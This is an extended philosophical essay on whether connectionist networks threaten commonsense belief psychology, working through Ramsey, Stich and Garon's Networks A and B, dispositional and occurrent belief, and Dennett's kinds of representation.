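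The other contrast in Dennett's title is between belief and opinion. Beliefs in his sense are basic dispositional states, which animals without language can have. Opinions depend on language, and a person acquires one by deciding that a sentence is true. Opinions seem to be propositionally modular, since people can list them, adopt them one at a time and later drop them. When Clouseau reasons that the butler is lying, he may well be using opinions. A defender of commonsense psychology could therefore require propositional modularity only of opinions, and allow the underlying beliefs to depend on a network without separate parts.

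*Belief and Knowledge*, a Brains Blog post that builds on work by Keith Frankish, makes a related distinction. It considers a juror who weighs the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty, and argues that in many such cases the resulting state is an intention, not a belief. However we classify the juror's state, the distinction protects only some of the examples. Henry can remember where his car keys are without ever having made up his mind about a sentence, and Alice can head for the office to send an e-mail without putting any of her beliefs into words.

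### Giving up causes

Scott Sehon agrees with Ramsey and colleagues that if certain connectionist models are correct, no mental state is a functionally discrete cause of behaviour, and he rejects some attempts to show otherwise. But he denies that everyday psychology is committed to the falsity of such models. He infers that everyday explanations of action are not committed to discrete inner causes, and so are not causal explanations. For example, "Alice went to the office in order to talk to her assistant" gives the purpose of her action, and Sehon holds that facts about purposes do not reduce to facts about causes.

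Egan would resist an early step in this inference, because she thinks a belief can be a cause without being a discrete part of the mechanism. An eliminativist would object to the claim that everyday psychology is compatible with the networks, which is the point in dispute. Sehon also reluctantly accepts that, on his view, physical science cannot explain why everyday psychology succeeds.

### The reason someone acted on

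Eliminativists have a general answer to attempts to weaken the first premise. They can say that if everyday psychology makes no claims about inner causes, it makes no sense to insist that Alice acted on one of her reasons and not the other, or that Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel and not his belief about the train. Donald Davidson made much the same point in 1963 against followers of Gilbert Ryle, who had held that explaining an action by a belief does not require citing a hidden cause.

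Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, illustrates Davidson's argument with Patrick, a graduate student who believes that a certain bottled meal drink is filling, nutritious and delicious. Any of these beliefs would make sense of his walking to the fridge to get one. But if Patrick went because he was hungry, only his belief that the drink is filling explains why he went. Davidson thought that this belief could be the one that explains the action only if it, or some mental event connected with it, caused the action.

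Curry rejects the argument and defends Ryle. A glass breaks because a stone hits it, but also because it is brittle, and brittleness is a disposition rather than an event. Ryle thought that beliefs were more like brittleness. On this view, to believe that the drink is filling is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the many ways that make sense if it is filling. Curry argues that Patrick's action only seems to fit all three beliefs equally well because we have described it in too little detail. Patrick walked to the fridge hungrily, not gluttonously, and only some of his beliefs involve a disposition to walk there in that way.

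But it is then hard to say what makes a walk a hungry one, since it might look exactly like a gluttonous one on film. Perhaps Patrick felt an urge that moved him. This would reintroduce inner causes, and Curry concedes that belief explanations may turn out to work by referring indirectly to such causes. Or perhaps the difference lies in what Patrick would have done had he not believed that the drink was filling. Curry uses the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between *dependence*, where one event would not have happened without another, and *production*, where one event brings another about. Ryle's followers can accept that actions depend on beliefs.

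Alice's case is a problem for that proposal. If she had not wanted to talk to her assistant, she might well have gone anyway to send her e-mail, in which case her going did not depend on the desire that explains it. When a second reason would have led to the same action, a desire can produce the action even though the action does not depend on it, and in everyday judgement we seem to go by what produced the action. A Rylean could look for finer differences, such as which room Alice headed for when she arrived, or whether she would have reconsidered on hearing that the assistant was ill. These would be good evidence of why she went, but it is harder to believe that her having gone for that reason consists only in such differences.

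The eliminativist's answer is therefore fairly strong against Ryle's followers. It also challenges Sehon, who needs to explain what made talking to the assistant, rather than sending e-mail, the purpose of Alice's trip. It is weaker against Egan, who keeps inner causes. She needs some difference inside Alice between going for one reason and going for the other. This constrains the mechanism, but less than requiring a separate part for every belief would, and it is about the most that the examples in the 1990 paper can support.

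### What ordinary people assume

Curry reviewed psychological research on how people attribute beliefs and found no experiment designed to test whether people regard beliefs as inner states that produce behaviour. Curry also argues that research on how people explain behaviour contains no evidence that they do. Psychologists in both fields usually assume that people see beliefs this way, often citing Davidson. This weakens Egan's appeal to attribution theory, because her evidence that people treat beliefs as causes comes partly from researchers who assumed it.

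Some findings bear on the question indirectly. Bertram Malle found that the more intentional people think a behaviour is, the more likely they are to explain it by the agent's reasons. In research from Henry Wellman's laboratory, preschool children gave almost entirely psychological explanations for intended actions and almost entirely physical ones for movements with physical causes. Children who pass false-belief tests also tend to be better at reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different. These findings are compatible with people thinking of beliefs as causes that produce actions, and equally with their thinking that actions merely depend on beliefs.

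Tania Lombrozo's 2010 experiments come closer. People's judgements about causation reflected both dependence and production when they explained accidental behaviour by its mechanism, but seemed to reflect only dependence when they explained intentional behaviour by its purpose. When an outcome depended on two agents who had both acted intentionally, participants rated them about equally as causes, even though only one had produced the outcome by a direct transfer. Curry takes this to favour Ryle, but the experiment concerned the link between agents and an outcome, not between a person's belief and her own action. It also did not test a case like Alice's, in which a second reason was ready to take over, because the outcome depended on both agents.

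Philosophers have also looked for clues in ordinary language. *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* compares "she did it because she believed she would lose her job" with "the branches broke because it was windy". Someone who says the second is describing the weather and does not suppose there is an object called windiness. Komorowska-Mach thinks people take in each other's perspectives as wholes, and language then forces them to report what they have noticed in separate pieces. She observes that nobody asks exactly how many beliefs a person has about a subject, which would be a natural question if people thought of beliefs as discrete objects. That is a fair point about beliefs in general, but people do count reasons, and readily say that Alice had two.

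Komorowska-Mach also mentions communities whose members understand one another well although their languages have no explicit words for belief or desire. Kalis reviews anthropological work on how people understand one another while hardly mentioning inner states. Such cases suggest that people could manage without attributing beliefs, but they provide little evidence about what people who do attribute beliefs are committed to.

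Surveys that ask people about "beliefs" might not show whether commonsense psychology is committed to propositional modularity. Moore (2021) argues in *Belief and Cognitive Science* that philosophers abstracted cognitive science's concept of belief from a messy everyday vocabulary. A colleague who explains that Alison charges around the office because "she thinks it makes her look busy" is attributing a belief to Alison without using the word. Komorowska-Mach worries that conventional surveys would impose a philosophical framework on respondents, and holds that the burden of proof lies with those who say that ordinary people take beliefs to be discrete inner things.

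A better experiment would describe Alice and her two reasons to participants and ask whether she might have acted on only one. Researchers would then add that her brain stores all her beliefs and desires in the same connections, with no separate trace of any of them, and ask whether she still has those beliefs and whether she could still have acted on one reason alone. If participants stopped attributing beliefs to her, that would support the demanding reading. If they still attributed beliefs to her but no longer thought she could have acted on one reason alone, individual efficacy would look less essential to belief than the 1990 argument requires. Egan should expect participants to keep attributing beliefs to Alice and to keep thinking she could have acted on one reason alone. On Egan's view, they should withdraw the beliefs only if told that Martians had been moving Alice's legs.

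## The two networks at the centre of the argument

Ramsey and colleagues built Network A to show that a memory can hold propositions without holding them separately. The network takes a coded sentence such as "Dogs have fur" and outputs a number. A number near 1 means "true" and a number near 0 means "false". They described the network as a tiny toy, meant to make distributed storage easy to see, not to model any large part of human memory.

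### Network A

Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input unit connects to every hidden unit, and each hidden unit connects to the output unit, which makes 68 weights. The hidden units and the output unit each have a bias as well, so the training program had 73 numbers to adjust.

The first eight input units encode the subject of the sentence, and the other eight encode what the subject is said to have. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0).

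| Word | Code | Units on |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 11000011 | 4 |
| cats | 11001100 | 4 |
| fish | 11110000 | 4 |
| fur | 00001111 | 4 |
| paws | 00110011 | 4 |
| legs | 00111100 | 4 |
| fleas | 00111111 | 6 |
| scales | 00110000 | 2 |
| fins | 00001100 | 2 |
| gills | 00000011 | 2 |

Ramsey and colleagues used backpropagation to train the network on sixteen sentences. Ten were true: dogs and cats have fur, paws and fleas; dogs have legs; and fish have scales, fins and gills. Six were false: dogs have scales and fins; cats have gills and fins; and fish have legs and fleas. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

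For "Dogs have fur", input units 1, 2, 7 and 8 are on to represent "dogs", and units 13 to 16 are on to represent "fur". Each hidden unit therefore uses eight weights and its bias, and the four hidden activations are 0.21, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.12. The output unit combines these activations using four more weights and its own bias, and produces 0.97, which means "true". This answer uses 41 of the network's 73 weights and biases.

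Most of those numbers also affect the answers to other sentences. The eleventh input unit, for example, is on for paws, legs, fleas and scales, so its four weights affect the answers to nine of the sixteen sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no distinct part of Network A represents any particular proposition. They therefore thought it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role, as one can ask of a semantic network.

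Ramsey, Stich and Garon exaggerated slightly when they said that any given weight helps to encode many propositions. Input units 9 and 10 are off in all sixteen sentences, and ordinary backpropagation does not change the weights leading from a unit while that unit is off. Eight of the 68 weights should therefore have kept their random starting values, and they encoded none of the propositions.

A more serious worry is that Network A only takes in one sentence and outputs a verdict on it. Unlike Clouseau, it never combines stored propositions to reach a further conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common objection to networks of this design, in which activation travels only from input to output, is that they are too weak to explain even short-term memory. So it is hard to tell whether the question about causal roles makes no sense because the storage is distributed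 or because the network does so little.

The network correctly output "true" for "Cats have legs" and "false" for "Cats have scales", although it had not been trained on either sentence. Ramsey and colleagues cited these answers against critics who claimed that such networks cannot generalise.

### One rule for sixteen sentences

A calculation from the published codes suggests how the network could have done this. The network needs hidden units. Without them, the output would depend on a single weighted total of the inputs, and every true sentence would need a higher total than every false one. We can test this requirement by adding up the codes of two true sentences, unit by unit, and doing the same for two false ones.

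| Sentence | Subject code | Predicate code |
|---|---|---|
| Fish have scales (true) | 11110000 | 00110000 |
| Dogs have legs (true) | 11000011 | 00111100 |
| *Sum* | 22110011 | 00221100 |
| Dogs have scales (false) | 11000011 | 00110000 |
| Fish have legs (false) | 11110000 | 00111100 |
| *Sum* | 22110011 | 00221100 |

The sums are identical, so whatever the weights are, the totals for the two true sentences add up to the same number as the totals for the two false ones. But if both true sentences had higher totals than both false ones, the true pair would add up to more, so no choice of weights can do the task.

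This would happen with any codes that used separate units for subjects and predicates, because both pairs contain the same two subjects and the same two predicates, matched differently. The problem has the same form as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that networks without hidden units cannot compute it (cited in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, 2025). Adding just one hidden unit would not help, because the output would still only rise or only fall as a single weighted total increased.

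Hidden units solve such problems by recoding the input. Berkeley's *Connectionism Reconsidered* describes them as detectors of the input properties that matter for the task. One such property here is the number of predicate units that are on. Fur, paws, legs and fleas each turn on at least four units, while scales, fins and gills each turn on two. A sentence about dogs or cats is therefore true when its predicate turns on at least four units, and a sentence about fish is true when its predicate turns on two.

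That rule fits all sixteen training sentences. It also gives the answers that Ramsey and colleagues reported for two untrained sentences, because "have legs" turns on four units and "have scales" turns on two. Three subjects and seven predicates make 21 possible sentences, so three others are missing from the training set. The rule correctly classifies all three, "Dogs have gills", "Fish have fur" and "Fish have paws", as false.

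Two hidden units are enough to apply it. Input units 3 and 4 are on only for fish, so we can give each of them a weight of 2 and each of the eight predicate units a weight of 1. Writing *x*ᵢ for the activation of input unit *i*, the total is

*T* = 2*x*₃ + 2*x*₄ + *x*₉ + *x*₁₀ + … + *x*₁₆

which is the number of active predicate units, plus 4 if the subject is fish. For the true sentences, *T* is 4 or 6. For the false ones it is 2, 8 or 10. Let one hidden unit switch on when *T* is above 3.5 and another when *T* is above 7.5. The sentence is true exactly when the 3.5 unit is on and the 7.5 unit is off. An output unit can check this with a threshold of its own, much as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a unit that computes "and" because its threshold is too high for either input to reach alone.

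This does not show that Network A worked this way. It had four hidden units with smooth responses, and backpropagation may have found another solution. For example, no predicate in the training set is true of one of dogs and cats and false of the other, so a network that simply treated cats like dogs would also get both untrained sentences right. The sixteen sentences follow a very simple pattern, so the network did not need to store them one by one, and its success with new sentences is some evidence that it did not.

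If so, there are two possible reasons why nobody can find sixteen separate states in Network A. Perhaps sixteen propositions share the same weights, as Ramsey and colleagues believed. Or perhaps there was only ever one regularity to store, in which case the missing states are weak evidence about how a distributed memory holds facts. People also know regularities, and most of us could say that wombats have fur without having learned it as a separate fact. But nothing else Henry believes implies that his car keys are in the refrigerator. A model of factual memory has to store facts like that one, and Network A was never trained on any.

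Other networks did have to learn exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network learned that "go" becomes "went", which no rule about English verbs would predict, and stored this in the same weights as the regular verbs. Distributed weights can therefore hold exceptions, and Ramsey and colleagues could have made their case with a less orderly set of sentences, for instance by training their network to accept that cats have fleas and dogs do not.

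### Network B

Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs", which they coded as 11110000 11001000. They wrote that the differences between Networks A and B are "many and widespread" and do not correspond to the proposition that only Network B stores.

The published diagrams confirm this. The bias on the first hidden unit is 94 in Network A and 38 in Network B. In Network A, two hidden units raise the output and two lower it, whereas in Network B three raise it and one lowers it. Ramsey and colleagues also used the two networks to argue that networks that store "dogs have fur" need not share any feature that a connectionist could describe.

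But it is unclear how many of these differences come from adding the sentence about fish eggs. The final weights that backpropagation produces depend partly on the random weights it starts from, and Ramsey and colleagues do not report whether the two networks had the same starting weights. If they didn't, many of the differences would probably have appeared even with identical training sentences. The obvious control would have been to retrain Network A on the original sixteen sentences from new starting weights and see how much changed.

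Some differences between networks are also just differences in labelling. If we swap two hidden units along with all their connections, every output stays the same, and four units can be ordered in 24 ways. With the usual S-shaped response function, we can also reverse a hidden unit without changing any output, by changing the sign of its bias and of every weight into and out of it, then correcting the output unit's bias. Together these operations give 24 × 2⁴ = 384 versions of the same network, most of which look very different. We therefore learn nothing by comparing the "first" hidden unit of Network A with the "first" hidden unit of Network B. The two networks really do differ, because the weights into their output units also have different sizes, but they may be more alike than their diagrams suggest.

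Network A could also have stored the extra proposition with changes to only four weights. The code for eggs turns on input unit 9, which is off in all sixteen of the original sentences. Suppose we adjust only the four weights from unit 9 to the hidden units, until each hidden unit receives the same total for "Fish have eggs" as for "Fish have scales". The two sentences then produce the same output, which is above 0.9. The outputs for the original sixteen sentences don't change, because unit 9 contributes nothing to them. Restoring the four old weights would remove only the new proposition.

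Four numbers out of 73 would then determine whether the network had "Fish have eggs" in memory. That is close to what Henry's story requires, where he loses a single belief. It is further from what Clouseau's story requires, because those four weights would play no part in inferences about other subjects. They would also affect the output for "Dogs have eggs", so it would be too simple to say that they represent only the proposition about fish. And this works only because Ramsey and colleagues happened to give eggs input units that no other predicate uses. Still, the wide differences between A and B reflect how they trained the networks, and do not show that a network of this shape could store the new proposition only by changing throughout.

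### Could the propositions be there but hidden?

Some critics suspected that the networks do store propositions discretely, but in a way that is hard to see. The weights might look jumbled, yet someone who understood them might be able to erase a single proposition, just as one can erase a single item from a word processor's scattered memory.

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they had no argument that came close to showing that a hidden code of this kind was impossible, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. But they thought the critics had to show that such a code was likely, because its "mere logical possibility" was hardly a threat.

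It is fair to ask critics for evidence, but the main evidence on the other side is also what we would expect if there were a hidden code. That evidence is that each answer depends on many weights and each weight affects many answers. In the earlier example, a network with two weights output "true" for only the first proposition when the weights were (½, ½). To make it output "true" for the second as well, we changed the weights to (1, 0), which means adding (½, −½). This changes the output by ½ + ½ = 1 for the second proposition, coded as (1, −1), and by ½ − ½ = 0 for the first, coded as (1, 1). Both weights affect the output for both propositions, yet each proposition has its own component, which we can add or subtract without affecting the other.

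The example works because the network only adds. In Network A, the hidden units squeeze their totals before passing them on, so its contents may not separate in the same way. It is also debatable whether a component like (½, −½), which no single weight contains, is the kind of state that could be active on one occasion and inactive on another. But the example shows that we can't infer that stored items are inseparable just because they share weights.

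Researchers have since found hidden structure in networks that looked opaque. Berkeley reports that in 1995 he and his colleagues analysed a network trained to judge whether simple arguments were valid, and found that it had developed rules, many of them close to the textbook rules of natural deduction. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports implicit symbolic structure in the representations of a wide range of networks that have no explicit symbols, but argues that these networks only approximately implement symbol systems. Such results make it harder to treat hidden structure as only a logical possibility.

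However, the critics of 1990 needed a particular kind of hidden structure, with a separate state for each stored proposition. A network can contain rules or structured representations without having such states. If someone analysed Network A and found that it counted active predicate units, as in the calculation above, they would have found an intelligible order in its weights but would be no closer to finding a belief that dogs have fur.

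In 1991, Hugh Clapin similarly argued that Ramsey and colleagues infer too much from the difficulty of identifying symbols inside their network. He thought we could accept that the network does something of interest to psychology and still hold that people have beliefs, because networks of this kind might supplement a belief-based account of the mind instead of competing with it.

This summary of their position is a little unfair, since they require beliefs to be functionally discrete, not easy to spot. It is a better criticism of how they use Networks A and B. They display the weights, observe that nothing there resembles a proposition, and conclude that nothing there could function as one. They could have tested this directly by looking for the smallest change to the weights that makes Network A output "false" for "Dogs have fur", then counting how many of the other fifteen answers it spoils.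 If every such change spoiled several others, they would have had much better evidence that the propositions are inseparable. With only 73 numbers to search, this would not have been a large project even in 1990.

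## Momentary activation patterns and lasting beliefs stored in weights

Other critics, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that the beliefs in Network A are in its hidden units. The momentary values of these units, such as the four that "Dogs have fur" produces, make up an activation pattern. Four numbers specify a point in a four-dimensional space, just as three numbers specify a position in a room. The propositions share the same weights, but if each one puts the network at a different point, we could say that the network believes a proposition when it is at that proposition's point.

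Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs persist when people aren't thinking about them, but an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant sentence. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they have probably not thought about it today. As Lycan remarked, people have many beliefs even when they are asleep. A person also has an enormous number of beliefs at once, whereas Network A has at most one activation pattern at a time.

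Philosophers call a belief *standing* if someone holds it over time, whether or not it is in use, and *occurrent* if it is in use now. The kangaroo example shows that activation patterns in a network like this cannot be standing beliefs. The point about numbers is less general, because some other models keep many patterns active at once. Neither point rules out that a pattern could be an occurrent belief.

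Even that more modest proposal needs revising, because Network A also produces a pattern for "Fish have legs" and then outputs "false". Producing a pattern is therefore more like considering a proposition than believing it, and the belief would have to include the pattern's effect on the output unit.

Different propositions also need not have different activation patterns. In the simple two-unit solution to Network A's task described earlier, all ten true sentences switch on one hidden unit and leave the other off. These sentences therefore share one activation pattern, and on this proposal the belief that dogs have fur would be the same state as the belief that fish have gills. Hidden units with smoother responses would hardly help, because the ten sentences produce only two different weighted totals. Network A may well have a different pattern for every sentence, but a network can answer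 them all correctly without this.

### Beliefs as dispositions

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that standing beliefs might be like solubility, which a sugar cube has even when there is no water nearby. On this proposal, the belief that dogs have fur is the network's disposition to produce a certain activation pattern when it receives "Dogs have fur". The network keeps this disposition while it processes other sentences or none, and it can have sixteen such dispositions at once. The proposal therefore deals with the kangaroo example. Some critics added that the old distinction between standing and occurrent beliefs might be the distinction between these dispositions and the patterns they produce.

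Ramsey and colleagues accept that the dispositions last, but deny that they can work the way common sense says beliefs do. According to common sense, Clouseau's belief about the train can help to produce a conclusion while his belief about the hotel plays no part, or the reverse. But when a network reacts to one sentence and is also disposed to react in certain ways to two others, they see no obvious way to interpret the claim that those further dispositions played a role in its reaction, or the claim that they did not. They conclude that the disposition behind one pattern is "functionally inseparable" from the disposition behind another.

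Inseparability can mean that the dispositions depend on the same weights. In Network A this is only partly true. An input unit that is off contributes nothing, so we can count the weights and biases each answer depends on. The answer to "Dogs have fur" depends on 41 and the answer to "Fish have scales" on 33, but they share only 17. Other pairs overlap much more. The answer to "Dogs have fleas" depends on 49, including all 41 for "Dogs have fur".

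Even two dispositions with exactly the same physical basis need not always be active together. Copper conducts both electricity and heat because some of its electrons move freely. A copper spoon laid across the terminals of a battery drains it because copper conducts electricity, while a copper spoon left in hot soup can burn someone's finger at the handle because copper conducts heat. The free electrons are involved in both cases, but we can easily tell which disposition mattered in each.

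The spoon example also suggests an answer to a puzzle in Ladbury's *The Idea of a Cognitive Science* (2000). Ladbury thinks that if several propositions were stored in exactly the same units, weights and biases, the supposed representations would be indistinguishable in both structure and function, and asks how anyone could tell them apart. They would have the same structure, but we can distinguish them by what triggers them and what follows, as we do with the two kinds of conduction.

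Dispositions may also not cause anything. Jackson himself had argued in 1982, with Elizabeth Prior and Robert Pargetter, that a disposition is distinct from its physical basis and that the basis does all the causing. If that is right, the proposal faces a dilemma. If beliefs are dispositions, they can be distinct from each other, but they have no effects. If beliefs are the physical bases of dispositions, they have effects, but two beliefs with the same basis would be a single state.

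Many philosophers would reject the first half of the dilemma and say that the spoon's conductivity is a cause of the flat battery in any sense that matters to common sense. I think the defender of belief should agree, because otherwise far more than beliefs would no longer count as causes, including sugar's solubility when it dissolves and a glass's brittleness when it breaks.

The comparison with the spoon also shows a worse problem for the proposal. We can tell the two kinds of conduction apart because one is triggered by a voltage and the other by a difference in temperature. On the proposal, the trigger for Clouseau's belief about the hotel is the sentence "The hotel is closed for the season". But he receives neither that sentence nor the one about the train when the butler tells his story. Neither disposition is triggered, yet he concludes that the butler is lying. As the proposal defines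 them, such dispositions clearly play no role in other episodes, though Ramsey and colleagues say only that it is unclear whether they do.

A defender could reply that this definition of the disposition is too narrow. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, draws on Ryle but includes dispositions to think and to have conscious experiences as well as to behave. On such an account, believing that the hotel is closed could include being disposed to distrust anyone who claims to have slept there. If the butler had mentioned only the hotel, he would have triggered that disposition but not the one about the train.

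The butler mentioned both the hotel and the train. A flat battery and a burnt finger are different results, so we can tell which disposition produced each, but Clouseau's two dispositions lead to the same conclusion, so we can't tell from it which one he used. If he relied only on what he knew about the hotel, then something involving the hotel and not the train must have happened in him between hearing the story and reaching the conclusion. His dispositions stayed the same throughout, so they cannot be what happened.

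### Different accounts for standing and occurrent beliefs

An activation pattern is suited to fill this gap because it occurs at a particular time and has effects. Egan therefore suggests using both proposals. A network's learning history and connection strengths may explain its standing beliefs, and the current activation pattern over its hidden units may explain the occurrent beliefs that cause a particular behaviour. She sees no reason to require one account to cover both kinds of belief. Ramsey and colleagues seem to require this when they reject activation patterns because they do not last and dispositions because they are not separately active.

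Egan suggests that Clouseau's standing belief about the hotel contributes to his conclusion if it produces an active state that helps cause the conclusion. His belief about the train plays no part if no corresponding active state occurs. On this view, the two standing beliefs can share all their weights and still differ in their causal roles, because the active states corresponding to them are separate.

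Network A never combines stored propositions, so it could not work like this. Ramsey and colleagues are right that it makes no sense to ask which of its standing beliefs it relied on. But a network that passed through several activation patterns before answering could pass through one for the hotel belief and none for the train belief, even if it stored beliefs in the same way. Finding out whether it had done so would take a further test of which belief it used.

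Egan adds that symbolic models also treat some beliefs differently from others. They store only core beliefs explicitly, while derived beliefs, such as the belief that 3 is less than 5,000,017, are dispositions. For Fodor, the core cases are those that correspond to actual episodes in a mental process. Because nobody had explained how derived beliefs could take part in a mental process, Egan concludes that there was no classical account of standing belief.

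That conclusion is too strong. She treats standing beliefs and derived beliefs as the same thing, but a semantic network can store "cats have paws" for years without using it, which is a good account of an individual standing belief. Ramsey and colleagues could also explain how a derived belief comes to have effects. Suppose Clouseau has never considered whether the hotel served breakfast this morning. When the question matters, he infers that it did not because the hotel is closed, and this adds an item to his memory that can cause further conclusions. Before that, only his belief that the hotel is closed had any effects. So in a symbolic model, every belief that has effects is a separate item when it has them.

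But this answer allows a belief to be a mere disposition until someone uses it, as Egan's suggestion about networks must too. If I have believed all my life that 3 is less than 5,000,017, although nothing in my head was devoted to it, then a standing belief need not be a discrete state. Ramsey and colleagues would have to limit the requirement to core beliefs, such as Henry's belief about his car keys. That would be reasonable, since people do seem to store such isolated facts one at a time. But they would need an argument that common sense distinguishes core beliefs from others, and their examples do not provide one.

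### Beliefs that work in the background

Some beliefs seem to have effects without ever becoming occurrent. Someone who knows that the bottom stair is loose may step over it while absorbed in conversation. *Structural Content* (2022) offers an account of such cases based on systems that learn. Learning installs connections that carry content. The agent does not explicitly use this content when reasoning about what to do, but the physical state that carries it helps cause behaviour, given the agent's occurrent beliefs and desires.

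This account gives a standing belief both content and effects while it remains in the background. It works best when each lesson creates its own connection, such as one from seeing the stair to taking a longer step. If many lessons have adjusted the same connections, the state that helps cause the long step also encodes everything else the agent has learned, and we again have to ask which belief helped cause the step.

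Terence Horgan and John Tienson accepted that a mind might store what it knows in this holistic way, but denied that this threatens belief. They developed the view in several works of the 1990s, including a 1995 paper on connectionism and the commitments of folk psychology. *A nonclassical framework for cognitive science* (Horgan and Tienson 1994) describes a mind at three levels. The top level concerns transitions between cognitive states, such as going from one thought to another, and the bottom level concerns the physical parts. The middle level is the system's mathematical design, which classical theorists take to be something like a program. Horgan and Tienson take it to be a dynamical system, whose present state determines how its state will change according to some mathematical rule. Horgan calls the resulting view "dynamical cognition" in *Connectionism and the philosophical foundations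 of cognitive science*.

We can picture such a system as a ball rolling over a landscape. Each position of the ball represents a possible activation pattern, so a network with a thousand units needs a landscape with a thousand dimensions. The weights determine the slopes, and learning reshapes them. The ball tends to roll into hollows, where it may rest for a while. Horgan and Tienson call information *morphological content* when a system has it because of the landscape's lasting shape and not because of any currently active pattern.

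Potrč (2015), in *Dispositional Beliefs*, applies the idea to standing beliefs. In Potrč's account, each belief is a point in the landscape that the system may move towards, and the belief becomes occurrent when the system stops there. Only one belief is occurrent at a time, but innumerable others remain in the background. This fits the kangaroo example well, since the hollow for "kangaroos are marsupials" lasts for years alongside many others, however rarely the ball rolls into it.

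According to Potrč, standing beliefs have two kinds of effect. They can motivate action, as when someone who noticed a cup of tea on the table reaches for it an hour later. They also help to form new beliefs. A person who sees a chair recognises it as one almost by reflex, without drawing an inference, thanks to standing beliefs about chairs. These standing beliefs contribute to an occurrent belief without first becoming occurrent themselves.

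Potrč therefore claims that standing beliefs meet two of the three conditions in propositional modularity, since they have content and help to cause other beliefs and behaviour. Potrč does not claim they are functionally discrete in the sense that Ramsey and colleagues require. He explicitly gives up the picture of beliefs as "pebbles" waiting for inferences to move them around, and holds that the standing beliefs in the landscape all influence one another.

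The landscape still separates beliefs more than Network A does. Two hollows are in different places even if the same weights shape both, and there is a fact about which of them the ball passed through. If it stopped in the hotel hollow and never went near the train hollow, Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel. This is a version of Egan's suggestion, and it works for the same reason, which is that the separate events are occurrent states.

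The landscape's implications are less clear for a belief that works in the background. The ball's path depends on the slopes it crosses, and every lesson that changed the weights may have changed those slopes a little. We could try to isolate the contribution of the belief about the loose stair by asking how the ball would have rolled without that hollow, but there are many ways to fill in a hollow by adjusting shared weights, and they may alter the surrounding slopes differently. Unless something makes one of these adjustments the right one, there may be no definite answer to how much that belief, rather than its neighbours, contributed to the longer step.

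## Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Ramsey and colleagues say that the weights of Network A encode sixteen propositions, but that no part of the network represents any one of them. Both claims can be true, because a system can hold information in more than one way. But a proposition may have effects of its own only if the system holds it in a particular way, so we need to know which way belief requires.

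### Three memories that hold the same fact

Dennett distinguished three kinds of representation in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982). A system *explicitly* represents something if it physically stores an item that has that content and that the system can interpret and use. It *implicitly* represents whatever follows logically from what it represents explicitly. In an example from Spitzer's *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up.

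*Tacit* representation is harder to define, and Dennett explained it with a pocket calculator. When someone enters 2 + 2, the calculator displays 4 without looking up the answer or deriving it from stored axioms. Its engineers built circuits that behave according to the rules of arithmetic. Dennett says it has "the dispositional competence to produce explicit answers to explicit questions". If the calculator instead looked up sums in a stored table, the table's entries would be explicit representations.

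Three different memories all answer "true" to "Dogs have fur". A list that contains this sentence represents the fact explicitly. A list that contains "All mammals have fur" and "Dogs are mammals", together with a program that draws inferences, represents it implicitly. Network A represents it tacitly, if it represents it at all.

We can remove the fact from the first memory by deleting one line. Removing it from the second means deleting one of the premises, and deleting "All mammals have fur" may also remove the fact that cats have fur. Nobody has identified anything we could delete to remove the fact from the third.

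### Kirsh on cheap information

People tend to think of explicit information as like words on a page. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, identified four features of such words. They have a definite location, they keep their meaning when moved, their meaning is definite, and a reader who knows the language can grasp it without interpretation. Kirsh doubted that the first three carry over to the mind in any simple way and gave most weight to the fourth. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, quotes Kirsh as writing that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed", retrieved or otherwise used. A system should be able to read an explicit item in constant time, meaning that the time needed does not grow with the size of the problem.

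If explicitness is measured by speed of retrieval, Network A represents the fact that dogs have fur more explicitly than the other two memories do. It needs only one pass through its four hidden units, however many sentences it has learned. If the first memory is a list of a million unordered sentences, a program may have to read them all to find the one about dogs. The second memory may be much slower, since some theorems have taken mathematicians centuries to derive from axioms that fit on a page.

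Kirsh would probably reject that result, because he also required the items that carry information to be easily separable from each other. Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin dropped that requirement. They counted knowledge superposed in a network's weights as explicit if the system can use it easily, and Clark added that the system should be able to use it in a variety of ways. Network A does poorly on Clark's criterion, because it can judge the sentence "Dogs have fur" but can't use the fact to conclude that the sofa will need cleaning. *Explicitness with psychological ground* takes a position between Kirsh's and that of Clark and Clapin. It keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

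Steiner objects that Clark and Clapin confuse how a system stores information with how easily the system can access it. An early stage of vision may contain information that the rest of the mind cannot access, even though that information is physically present and used in visual processing. Clark and Clapin's view also fails to distinguish information that a system could use now from information that it is using now. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find beliefs in a network by their standard. Clouseau can recall equally easily that the hotel was closed and that the train was cancelled, and this would be true whichever belief he had relied on. We therefore cannot use ease of access to determine which belief led him to conclude that the butler was lying.

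### Ramsey's doubts about tacit representation

Ramsey later questioned whether tacit representation is representation at all. His book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) begins with the solid spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system the stars circled the Earth, and a solid sphere explained how they kept their positions relative to each other. Copernicus kept the spheres, even though in his system the Earth turned and nothing had to carry the stars round. Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists have done much the same with representations, which helped explain cognition in symbolic models but have been carried over into theories that don't need them.

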